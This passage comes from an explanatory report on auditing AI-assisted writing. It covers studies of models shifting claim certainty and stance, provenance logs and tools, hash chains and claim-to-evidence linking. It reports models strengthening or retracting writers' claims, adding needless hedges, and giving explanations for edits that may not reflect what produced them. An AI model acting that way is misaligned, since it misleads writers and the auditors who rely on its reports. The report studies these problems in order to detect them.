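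The team also had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. The share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat, so repeated paraphrasing made the text more certain overall. If each paraphrase had affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). As in DELEGATE-52, the first rewrite did the most damage. In the scientific sentences, almost all of the change came with the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges for the models to remove, but the team did not establish that this caused the difference.

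Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When rewriting scientific sentences as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent for the much smaller Haiku. But the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version.

Careful instructions did not solve the problem either. The team told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Average distortion fell from 51 to 40 per cent for scientific paraphrases and from 64 to 42 per cent for news. The models now raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the average shift was close to zero, but about four in ten rewrites still differed from the original in certainty.

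These results come from single sentences, which lack the surrounding text that might help a model judge how firm a claim should be. The team therefore ran a similar test on 500 academic abstracts and found that revision changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The lower overall rate is encouraging for people revising whole reports, but the team has not yet checked this version of the measure against human judgements.

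In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) counted words to avoid the problem of differing impressions. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 a cautiously worded paragraph and its data, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program marked a revision as drifted if it contained a number the data did not support, more promotional words such as "dramatically", or fewer hedges than the original. All 45 revisions drifted. On average, both models removed between three and four hedges per revision. GPT-4o mini also added almost two promotional words per revision, while GPT-5.2 added only two across its 15 revisions.

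The team then repeated the test with rules requiring the models to stay within the evidence. Neither model added promotional words, and both removed far fewer hedges, at most about one per revision. But 63 per cent of GPT-4o mini's revisions and 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's still drifted.

This is a preliminary result from three invented paragraphs and two older models. Asking a model for "compelling" text is almost asking it to strengthen the claims. The count also gives every lost hedge the same weight, so shortening "may possibly" to "may" could count as drift even though the claim has hardly changed. But people do ask for more compelling text, and a writer who adds a rule against overclaiming might reasonably expect it to work more than 40 per cent of the time.

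### Changed stance

A text's *stance* is the position it argues for as a whole. It can change even when every remaining sentence is acceptable, for example if a revision removes the arguments on one side. A change in stance differs from the shifts in writers' own opinions in the autocomplete experiments, because a model can change a text's stance without changing the writer's opinion.

In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 45 people wrote essays about money and happiness without a model, and 55 were allowed to use one. The team classified 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40 per cent of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it does not, or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without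 a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 essays were neutral without a model, about 51 would be neutral with heavy use.

The model may not have caused the whole difference. The team assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write their essay, and they might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9 per cent figure leaves out the light users. The light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone, which fits either explanation.

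Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, even though they found the essays less creative and much less in their own voice. An auditor should therefore not take a writer's satisfaction with a report as a sign that it reflects the writer's views.

The team's other comparison, of the 86 student essays about self-driving cars, does not depend on who chose to use a model. Each student had revised their own draft in response to the same expert comments that the models received, so the team could compare the student's and the models' revisions of every essay. The team converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each revision had moved from the original draft.

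The models' revisions changed the essays much more than the students' own revisions, which made only small changes. Requests to complete or expand an essay produced the largest changes, but even requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections produced noticeable ones. GPT-5 mini changed the essays most and Claude Haiku least.

An embedding also reflects style, which the models changed greatly. In general revisions they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, which made the essays less personal. An auditor therefore cannot use the distances to work out how many claims changed. The examples are more informative. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini reached the same conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. The student might agree with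 every sentence that remained, but a reader would no longer learn what opponents of the cars believed.

From such examples, Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the models moved essays towards support for self-driving cars. Heavy users' essays about happiness, however, were more often neutral. An auditor who knows only that a model revised a text therefore cannot assume which way the text's stance moved.

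To examine whether writers are more careful when their professional reputation is at stake, the team compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The human reviews were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, and the AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. Different people submitted the two sets of reviews, and the detector can make mistakes, so the comparison does not show how a particular reviewer's judgement changed. It does suggest that some professionals accept what a model emphasises as well as its wording.

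### Withdrawn claims

When a model revises a text, it sometimes tells readers that the writer's own claim does not hold. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* with *claim tracking*, which means listing the claims in one version of a text and recording what happened to each in a later version. They had a model do both steps, but an auditor can do them by hand for a short passage. Each claim receives one of six statuses. The table shows what could happen to the claim "The reminders reduced missed appointments."

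| Status | What the revision does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | States the claim with about the same strength and scope | "Missed appointments fell because of the reminders." |
| Strengthened | States it more firmly or more broadly | "Reminders reliably reduce missed appointments." |
| Weakened | Still makes the claim, but more tentatively | "The reminders may have reduced missed appointments." |
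| Scoped | Limits the claim to the cases studied | "At this clinic, the reminders reduced missed appointments." |
| Retracted | Denies the claim or says that nobody has shown it | "The figures do not show that the reminders reduced missed appointments." |
| Dropped | Leaves the claim out | (no sentence about the effect of the reminders) |

If several statuses fit, the tracker assigns the one that describes the largest change to the claim. Liao and colleagues count weakened and scoped claims together as "softened".

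Researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one so that it would withstand peer review. The paragraphs contained 482 claims. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9 per cent of them and softened 38 per cent. None of the other models retracted more than 1 per cent, although the other GPT versions from 5.2 onwards softened between 20 and 28 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent.

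The wording of the request made a large difference. In another experiment, the team gave GPT-6-astra the same paragraphs with different instructions, all for a paper going to a leading conference.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
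| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

GPT-6-astra retracted almost no claims when asked only to polish the paragraph. Asking for scientific accuracy led to about as many retractions as asking for a paragraph that would hold up under review, even though the accuracy request did not mention review. Asking the model to check the claims seems to be enough to make it retract some of them.

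Repeated criticism had a stronger effect in another experiment, in which a model reviewed a paragraph critically and revised it in response, for three rounds. After one round, the three most recent GPT versions had retracted between 11 and 25 per cent of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2 per cent. One paper's authors had written that their network had better stability properties, but the revision stated that they did not claim this. When the models only polished the text for three rounds, they retracted almost nothing.

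By the third round of criticism, GPT-6-astra's retraction rate had fallen from 25 to 17 per cent, but the share of claims missing from the text had risen from 8 to 30 per cent. The lower retraction rate therefore did not mean that the model had restored the authors' claims. Liao and colleagues read 12 claims that models had dropped in the later rounds and found that about half had disappeared when the model rewrote the paragraph as definitions and statements of scope. An auditor who compares only the last two versions of a report could miss a claim that disappeared earlier, so it is better to compare each version with the original as well.

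### Why models strengthen some claims and weaken others

Belem and colleagues found that most models made claims sound more certain, while Liao and colleagues found that recent GPT versions softened and withdrew them. The findings are compatible because the teams tested different models with different texts and requests. Asking for a news story encourages more confident writing than asking for a text that will survive peer review.

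Whether a model more often raises or lowers the certainty of claims can depend on the task. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news in Belem and colleagues' tests, it raised the certainty of 15 per cent and lowered that of 31 per cent. When it paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 16 per cent and lowered that of only 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty more often than it lowered it when rewriting the same scientific findings as news.

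The original wording also affects how a claim changes, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer and a confident one has more room to become weaker. Four of Belem and colleagues' five main models raised the certainty of at least half of the least certain scientific sentences. Radiology reports contain many hedges, while the passages in which computer scientists present their contributions probably contain fewer. This may partly explain why the two teams saw opposite trends.

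Differences in method may explain why Jha and colleagues' result still seems to conflict with the finding that polishing is fairly safe. Jha and colleagues asked for compelling as well as polished text, and their paragraphs were full of hedges that the models could remove. Liao and colleagues' main results count added qualifications and softened or retracted claims, so they would not show whether polishing had made a paragraph too confident. An auditor has to check for claims that have become stronger as well as claims that have become weaker.

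### When a change is a correction

A model that withdraws a claim may be right to do so. Liao and colleagues had two PhD students check 58 claims, and GPT-6-astra's revisions of them in response to likely reviewer concerns, against the full papers. The students did not know which model had written the revisions or what it had been asked to do. Both classed 18 of the changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary, and they disagreed or were less clear about the other four. None of the 18 withdrew a claim that both students thought the paper supported. Eight of the withdrawn claims went further than the results or contradicted them, and another eight were explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted.

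The check also showed that the retraction rates are uncertain. The automatic tracker had labelled 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, but the students agreed that only 18 were. Many of the other changes were probably closer to softening. GPT-6-astra's retraction rate of 7.9 per cent may therefore be too high, although two other automatic trackers also found that it retracted more claims than the models they compared it with.

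GPT-6-astra saw only one paragraph of each paper, so it could not check the claims against the rest of the evidence. One paper claimed that the plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their material more than other summaries did. GPT-6-astra wrote that the summaries' authorship and length did not establish this. An author who accepted that revision would have withdrawn a claim that readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed.

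Many of the qualifications that models added were of little use. The students examined 60 that had no basis in the original paragraphs, most of which GPT-6-astra had added. They agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious revisions harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain.

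When Liao and colleagues deleted only the added qualifications, two AI reviewers gave overall scores that were lower by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Some of that drop may be due to other content lost in the deletions. But if an organisation uses one model to revise its reports and another to assess them, the assessments may encourage qualifications that its readers do not need.

The clinic's explanation for the fall is supported only by timing, much like the explanations that GPT-6-astra withdrew. If a model changed "the reminders caused the fall" to "the figures do not show that the reminders caused the fall", the report would become more accurate. But if the analyst approved the new version without noticing the change, the report would contain a denial, written by the model, of something the analyst still believed.

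## Recording who wrote what while the document is written

Neither the analyst's memory nor the finished report can show who introduced a change that the analyst approved without noticing. A provenance log can.

### How a log shows who wrote each word

A provenance log lists the changes to a document in order. Each entry, or event, needs a time, an actor, an operation such as inserting or deleting, a position, and the text involved. When a model makes the change, the entry should also contain the prompt.

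Suppose the analyst asks a model to write about the coming year, and the model inserts this 20-word sentence: "Sending text reminders to every patient may reduce missed appointments at the clinic by a fifth over the next year." Two minutes later, the analyst changes "may" to "will". The log would contain three events. Each event's position is the number of characters before the change.

| Time | Actor | Operation | Position | Text | Prompt |
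|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Model | Insert | 0 | The whole sentence | "Add a sentence on what the reminders could achieve next year" |
| 10:04:37 | Analyst | Delete | 40 | "may" | none |
| 10:04:39 | Analyst | Insert | 40 | "will" | none |

To find out who wrote each part, a program replays the events from an empty page and labels each character with its author. The first event adds 115 characters labelled "model". The second removes three of them, and the third adds four labelled "analyst". Neighbouring characters with the same label form a span, and this labelling is called *span ownership*. The finished sentence has a four-letter span from the analyst with a long span from the model on either side.

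Saved versions of the document contain less information than a complete list of events, because a program can rebuild any saved version from the list but not the list from the saved versions. Comparing the sentence before and after the edit would show that "will" had replaced "may", but not necessarily who made the change or why. If the analyst inserted a suggestion, read it and deleted it between two saves, neither version would contain it, even if the analyst later put the same idea into their own words.

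### A shared vocabulary for provenance

Different programs can describe the same history in incompatible ways. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for describing such histories, called PROV. Its three basic terms are *entity*, a thing with a history, such as a dataset or a sentence; *activity*, something that uses or produces entities; and *agent*, a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

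In the clinic example, the model is the agent for an activity called "drafting", which produces the sentence with "may". The analyst is the agent for "revising", which uses that sentence and produces the one with "will". PROV can also record that the second sentence derives from the first, and that the model acted on the analyst's behalf.

An entity in PROV can be an idea as well as a piece of text. A log could therefore list a claim separately from the sentence that states it and link the claim to whoever contributed it. A person would usually have to add that link, because a program that records keystrokes cannot directly detect whose idea they express.

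### What a percentage leaves out

The model wrote 19 of the 20 words in the finished sentence, or 95 per cent, and almost 97 per cent of the characters. Neither figure shows that the analyst's one word turned a possibility into a prediction. If missed appointments fall by only a tenth next year, the analyst's version will be wrong, although the model's would still be defensible. A reviewer who wants to know why the report is so certain should therefore question the analyst.

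The percentage does not show where the rest of the claim came from either. In the example, the prompt mentioned no figure, so the model supplied the reduction of a fifth and the analyst supplied the certainty. If the prompt had been "Say that reminders may cut missed appointments by a fifth next year" and the model had written the same words, the text would still be 95 per cent the model's, but the whole claim would be the analyst's. An auditor can tell these cases apart only if the log contains the prompt.

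Some organisations set percentage limits anyway. In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues (2024) reviewed rules on AI-assisted writing from publishers, universities and public bodies. They found that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, limited AI-generated text to 5 per cent of a work without explaining how to measure it. An analyst who accepted a model's suggestion to change "may" to "will" in their own sentence would be well within such a limit.

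### Tools that record the writing process

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) provided one of the first large public logs of people writing with a language model. The log covers 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and argumentative essays, with suggestions from GPT-3 that they could accept, dismiss or edit. According to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), the log distinguishes 13 types of event and stores 17 pieces of information about each. Lee and colleagues collected it to study what GPT-3 could contribute, not for auditing, but they also published a tool for replaying every session.

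In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) later replayed these sessions and labelled every character. Writers deleted only 7.2 per cent of the model's characters, compared with 9.6 per cent of their own. The low deletion rate could mean that writers accepted suggestions uncritically, or that they chose short suggestions they already agreed with. They typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, which is long enough to read a sentence but not to check a fact.

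Of the longer code suggestions that programmers accepted in a separate dataset, only 13.7 per cent stayed fully intact. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ in many ways and the researchers measured survival differently. One possible reason for the difference is that wrong code often fails visibly, whereas a mistaken explanation in a clinic report does not.

The commercial editor iA Writer relies on writers to label text themselves. iA's *Track Authors and AI* tells them to mark text they have pasted from a chatbot, which the editor then shows in a paler shade. The editor underlines text from other people. Writers can also paste an AI-edited version over their own draft, and the editor dims only the changes. If a chatbot had changed "may" to "will" in the analyst's own sentence, only "will" would be dimmed, making the change easy to spot. But the labels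 are reliable only if the writer applies them consistently, and they don't record what the writer asked the chatbot to do.

HaLLMark, a research tool from Hoque and colleagues, automates more of this work. It puts a text editor next to a chat with GPT-4 and links each passage to the prompt that produced it. Text that the writer pastes from the chat turns orange, for "AI-written". If the writer rewrites part of it, that part is then labeled as the writer's. Writers can mark text green, for "AI-influenced", when they think the model shaped it even though they chose the words. The team tried to detect such influence automatically but found the methods too unreliable. A timeline shows when the writer wrote and when they prompted the model, and a pie chart shows the share of text in each category.

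To test HaLLMark, the team asked 13 published creative writers to spend 20 minutes on each of two short stories, one written with HaLLMark and the other with a plain editor and chat. The writers sent similar numbers of prompts with each. AI wrote 13.7 per cent of the finished text with the plain editor and 3.5 per cent with HaLLMark. The writers marked another 3 per cent of the text in the HaLLMark stories as AI-influenced. They also felt more comfortable publishing those stories under their own names, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the others.

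The lower share of AI text does not necessarily mean that the model contributed fewer ideas, because HaLLMark counts modified words as the writer's own. One writer said that seeing the percentage "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". Rewording a model's idea lowers the percentage without changing where the idea came from, and it may also make the origin harder to remember, as happened in *The AI Memory Gap*. The green label could make up for this, but only when writers notice the influence and choose to report it.

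DraftMarks, by Siddiqui and colleagues, stores the author, the prompt, and the model's full response with each span of AI text. It also stores feedback that the writer requested but never pasted into the document. The reader sees this history as marks on the page. Masking tape covers passages that the model wrote, smudges show where it reworded existing text, and traces of glue show where the writer removed a suggestion. Clicking on eraser crumbs reveals the prompt. One form of the tape distinguishes phrases that the model added from phrases already in the writer's prompt, which helps an auditor tell whose claim a passage contains.

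DraftMarks saves a new version when the writer inserts or completely removes a span of AI text, or deletes at least ten characters from one. This threshold suits a tool for showing how much someone revised, but it works poorly for tracking certainty, because most hedges, such as "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "suggests", are shorter than ten characters. When the analyst changes "may" to "will", DraftMarks can still label the new word as human, but it won't save the edit as a new version. To find the change, an auditor would have to compare the sentence with the model's original output.

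The tools also handle pasted text differently. DraftMarks treats anything it can't match to keystrokes as AI-generated, including text that the writer pastes from another program. If the analyst pasted in their own notes, DraftMarks would attribute them to AI, while iA Writer would leave them in the analyst's colour unless the analyst marked them. Before using any figure for the share of AI text, an auditor needs to know which rule produced it.

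### What different readers want from a record

The teachers Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed about DraftMarks wanted detailed traces because the traces showed what a student was struggling with. For example, one student might repeatedly ask for help with transitions between paragraphs, while another might paste the whole assignment into ChatGPT. But the teachers, who all worked in private schools with small classes, said they could use so much detail only if they had enough time for marking.

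The academic reviewers had less patience with it. One called it "extra work" and said, "I care about AI in the idea phase." General readers wanted evidence of the author's own voice and effort, and asked to see the prompts and the model's answers. Some trusted a text much less once they saw how much of it was under masking tape.

Like the reviewers, an auditor of claims mainly wants to know who contributed the ideas, but finding out for a disputed sentence can require the prompts and discarded drafts that the teachers and general readers asked for. A provenance summary for the whole report, with full detail for selected claims, would probably be more useful than either alone.

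The team then tested whether the marks helped people understand how a text was written. They gave 70 people who write or teach professionally a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT. Half saw DraftMarks, and the other half saw the essay with the AI sentences highlighted and the chat log beside it. The DraftMarks group answered an average of 4.3 of the seven questions correctly, and the other group 2.9. On one question, 51 per cent of the DraftMarks group were right, compared with 3 per cent of the other group.

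People with the chat log nevertheless felt almost as well informed, rating their information about the writing process at 5.2 out of 7, against 5.7 in the DraftMarks group. Siddiqui and colleagues call this an "illusion of process understanding". The study used a single essay, and even the DraftMarks group got more than a third of the answers wrong. Still, the result gives auditors good reason not to assume that reading through a chat log is enough. It is safer to start from one claim and look for the events that affected it.

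### What word processors and AI agents record

Ordinary word processors are better at recording who made a change than where the text came from. With Track Changes on, Microsoft Word attaches a name and a time to each insertion and deletion. Google Docs keeps a version history that shows which account made each edit. In both, a paragraph the analyst pastes from a chatbot appears under the analyst's name.

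Several products add more detail. Grammarly Authorship, for instance, distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the public documentation of seven such products with their own writing platform, Humanly. All seven record text changes and let a reader replay them, and all but one record clipboard use. Only Turnitin's and Grammarly's products record what AI assistance the writer used. The comparison comes from a competitor, and a feature could exist without being documented.

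Humanly logs 27 kinds of activity, including chats with its built-in assistant, requests to fix grammar or simplify a passage, and moments when the writer leaves the page. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* keeps a simpler log that includes each suggestion the writer accepts, so researchers can estimate how much of the final text came from the model.

Agents that edit files directly leave a different kind of record. As Xiao describes, Anthropic's agent Claude Code saves snapshots of files with the prompts that preceded the changes, and the coding tool aider keeps its changes in Git, which programmers use to track versions. But a single prompt may contain several instructions. If the analyst asks an agent to correct the grammar, add a citation and make the conclusion clearer, the snapshots will not show which instruction caused the agent to remove "may".

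Xiao's own tool, Reactant, avoids this by having the agent carry out one request at a time. The writer types each request into the document next to the passage it concerns, and Reactant stores the request's exact wording, the text before and after the edit and, where available, the name of the model. The agent must also list what it added, deleted or transformed, and Reactant checks that these edits turn the old text into the new text.

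That check cannot confirm every detail of the agent's account. An agent that corrects a word can produce the same text as one that deletes the word and writes an unrelated replacement, so Reactant relies on the agent's description of which it did. The record also has gaps. Xiao used Reactant to write the introduction to the paper about it, and the introduction's history contains 62 saved states: the starting text, 38 from recorded requests, and 23 from changes made outside the tool. Reactant labels these outside changes as having no recorded request, but the record doesn't show whether someone typed or pasted the new words. The analyst's "will" would be one of these changes.

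The record can still be useful in practice. Three colleagues used Reactant for four months. One of them traced a puzzling passage in a paper they were writing with a student to a vague instruction from the student, which had also led the agent to change a second file. The colleague did not have to rely on the student's memory of the request. Xiao acknowledges that three experienced researchers who know the tool's developer are not a fair test of how well it would work in an office.

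### Making a log hard to falsify

A log is weak evidence if its owner can secretly change it. Software can make changes detectable with a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a text of any length. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another text with the same hash.

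In a *hash chain*, each entry in the log carries the hash of the one before. If H is the method of calculating a hash and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the three events in the clinic example, the hashes are

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Suppose the analyst later regrets writing "will" and alters e₃ so that the model appears to have inserted it. This changes h₃ and every hash after it. Anyone who saved a later hash before the alteration can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer matches the saved hash.

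The chain offers little protection if the analyst holds the only copy. They could alter an event and recalculate the later hashes, or remove the last few events and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Someone else, such as the employer or a time-stamping service, therefore needs to keep the latest hash, but they would not have to see the log.

A *digital signature* shows who vouched for a record. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An analyst could sign a false log, so Humanly signs its certificates with its own key. The signature covers selected parts of the certificate and shows whether anyone has changed them since Humanly issued it. Zhu and colleagues found no similar protection in the documentation of the other seven products.

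HaLLMark, by contrast, lets writers edit their own histories. Hoque and colleagues designed it to help writers check and explain their use of AI, not to enforce rules. Editing gives writers more control, but a sceptical auditor would have to treat an edited history as the writer's own account of what happened.

The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose system is most familiar from photographs and video. In C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, each statement about a file's history is an "assertion". Software bundles the assertions into a "claim", signs it, and stores the result in a "manifest". A C2PA claim is therefore a signed record about a file, unlike a claim in a report.

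Plain text has no obvious place to store a manifest. Version 2.4 of the standard defines three methods, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation of a software library. A web page can carry the manifest in its code. Structured text, such as source code, can carry it in a comment or in a block at the top. For other text, software converts the manifest into a run of invisible characters.

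The invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library, the standard recommends them only where no other method is feasible. An organisation can also store the manifest separately from the text. C2PA's implementation guidance describes this option, along with trusted time stamps that prove a file and its manifest existed at a particular time.

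The manifest includes a hash of the text, so a checking program can detect a change to even one word. This works better for a whole report than for an extract, because a paragraph copied on its own no longer matches the hash, even if the invisible characters come with it. Anyone can strip those characters, so a missing manifest is no evidence that a person wrote the text alone. A valid manifest shows who signed the assertions and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the assertions are true. For the clinic report, it would make sense to sign the finished text together with the last hash of its provenance log, so that an auditor could confirm that the log and the report belong together.

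### What stays outside the log

A log records only what happens in the software that keeps it. A log of the clinic report alone would show the analyst typing the model's explanation for the fall and would label the sentence as human-written. A hash chain and a signature would protect that log from alteration but would not add what it missed.

Some tools look for indirect signs of outside help. Humanly records when a writer leaves the page, but not which website, program or device they used while away. Zhu and colleagues state that a writer could retype AI text from another screen or dictate it, and that a certificate cannot rule this out.

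Typing patterns can reveal extreme cases of AI use. Davalos and Zhang simulated people who paste in almost a whole document from AI and then edit it lightly. Their program recognised nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged only one of 1,447 real ones. But it struggled to distinguish ordinary collaboration with a model from writing with little or no AI, and Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that a method based on timing would miss someone who retyped AI text at a natural pace. An honest writer can also trigger a flag by pasting in a draft from another text editor. An auditor might use the method to detect that a whole report was pasted in at once, but it would miss a single explanation that the analyst retyped.

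Humanly has a detector for a different problem, AI agents that operate the keyboard themselves. It caught 17 of 20 submissions by an agent and wrongly flagged none of 17 by people. That is encouraging, but 17 people are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 16 per cent of people, it would flag nobody in a group of 17 about one time in twenty. The detector also doesn't address a person who retypes a model's text.

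Recording every chat would still leave some uncertainty about who thought of a claim first. If the model suggests the reminders as the cause at 10:02 and the analyst types the same explanation at 10:10, the analyst may have taken it from the model or may have thought of it the day before. A log that includes rejected suggestions at least shows which ideas the analyst had seen. Even a rejected suggestion can influence a text, as it did in *Reactive Writers*.

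Logs also largely lack the model's reasons for its edits. A log can store an explanation the model writes for an edit, but that explanation may not describe what produced the edit. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that a model's stated verdict could change after the fact to match an answer they had altered. An auditor can quote the model's explanation as part of the record, but should not assume that it gives the cause of the change.

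### Objections to keeping a log

The most obvious objection to a detailed log is that it amounts to surveillance, since it can show false starts, long pauses and foolish questions as well as the finished work. In a survey by Zhu and colleagues, 30 people who had written with Humanly gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety over recording. Another 30 people, who only inspected the results, gave it an average of 4.4 on questions about fairness and trust. The two groups answered different questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but some of the writers said that the detailed recording made them uneasy.

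Davalos and Zhang propose four rules in reply, which they wrote with students in mind:

- Tell writers in advance, in plain language, what the software records.
- Let writers see the same evidence as the people who assess them.
- Use a warning to start a conversation, never as a verdict.
- Before using the system, measure how often it wrongly flags different groups, since people writing in a second language pause differently.

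Davalos and Zhang also point out that their method needs only the timing and size of changes, not the text. This works well for a teacher who wants to spot wholesale copying, but it doesn't help much with auditing claims, because an auditor needs to read the prompts and the text to tell who supplied the reduction of a fifth or who changed "may" to "will".

Lawyers may object that a log preserves material they would normally keep confidential. Legal privilege protects certain communications between lawyers and clients, and often documents lawyers prepare for a court case. A full log might contain a candid prompt about the weaknesses of a case, or a paragraph the lawyer deleted. Whether privilege covers such records depends on the country and on how the lawyer used the model. Organisations need to decide what to keep and for how long before a dispute begins, because destroying records afterwards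 can be unlawful. Police forces that use Axon's report-writing software face a similar decision about the AI's first drafts.

Recording can also change how people write. Some writers who tried HaLLMark thought it could make others nervous about overusing the model, and one expected readers to "nitpick" the work of anyone who was completely open. Another was willing to share the timeline but not the percentage, fearing that readers would reduce the story to a single number. Hoque and colleagues reply that openness will carry less stigma as more writers practise it, though they admit that this depends on readers and publishers becoming more charitable. An employer can help by not setting a target for the percentage, so that analysts have less reason to reword the model's sentences just to improve a score.

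Letting the writer hold the log partly answers each objection. DraftMarks asks for explicit permission before recording anything, and readers in Siddiqui and colleagues' interviews thought writers should control what it captures. The clinic's analyst could keep the full log and give the employer only the latest hash. If a reviewer later questioned the forecast, the analyst could hand over the three events behind that sentence and keep the rest private.

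For this to work, the chain has to link hashes of the events instead of the events themselves. The analyst can then reveal one event and supply only the hashes of the others, and the reviewer can still recalculate the chain. The software should also add a random string to each event before calculating its hash. Otherwise, a reviewer could work out a short hidden edit such as "will" by trying likely words until one produced the right hash.

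Even if the writer keeps the log, a court could order its release. The writer may also choose to reveal only helpful events. The reviewer would see from the hashes that other events existed, and could ask for the ones immediately before and after the disputed edit. If the writer refused, the reviewer would know that the record was incomplete, but not what those events contained.

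## Linking each claim to its evidence

A complete provenance log of the clinic report could show that the model supplied the forecast of a fifth and that the analyst changed "may" to "will". An auditor also needs evidence links to check whether anything supports the forecast.

The auditor splits the text into claims, attaches each claim to a passage, dataset or calculation, and tests whether that source supports it. Suppose the booking records show 500 missed appointments in the three months before the reminders and 410 in the three months after. These figures *entail* that missed appointments fell by 18 per cent. If the figures are right, the claim must be true, because (500 − 410)/500 = 0.18. They do not entail that the reminders caused the fall, since the new booking system could also have caused it. A trial in which reminders worked at other clinics would make that explanation more likely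 but would not entail it either. A useful link therefore records what the source shows as well as where to find it.

### Matching claims with PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links a model's answers about scientific papers to claims in those papers. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists each paper's claims, paragraph by paragraph. Each claim must be a single checkable statement that makes sense on its own. A simpler program finds sentences in the paper that resemble each claim and stores them as possible evidence.

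When a reader asks a question, a model writes an answer and Gemini lists the answer's claims in the same way. Gemini then selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and pairs them with equivalent claims in the answer. The reader sees teal cards for the papers' claims that the answer includes, red cards for those it omits, and a bar showing the proportion included.

The red cards are especially useful to an auditor because ordinary citations show only the evidence a writer used. If the clinic's minutes recorded that the new booking system started in the same month as the reminders, a report could mislead readers by leaving this out, even if every sentence had an accurate link.

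PaperTrail can only show claims it finds. In tests, it found 88 per cent of the claims people had marked in biomedical abstracts, and 62 per cent of those an older model had listed from research papers. The older model's list probably contained mistakes, so the lower figure may be an underestimate. PaperTrail checks an answer's evidence by how closely it resembles the stored evidence, which is a weaker test than entailment. For example, "missed appointments fell" and "missed appointments rose" have opposite meanings but can score as very similar.

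The team tested whether the links changed how people worked by asking 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit two texts of about 300 words that a model had drafted from four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage for each highlighted sentence. Their average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 without it.

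Participants relied on the model's draft about as much with PaperTrail as without it. The team measured reliance by how much of the original wording remained, where 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lack of time may explain why lower trust did not lead to more editing. The team suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said they relied on the AI more "because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

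However, the reliance score does not distinguish someone who checked a claim, found it correct and left it alone from someone who never checked it. The study therefore leaves open whether evidence links encourage checking, but it suggests that making people more sceptical is not enough to make them correct a draft. An organisation that adopts such a tool should also give its reviewers time to use it.

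### Finding the part of a source that gives the same answer

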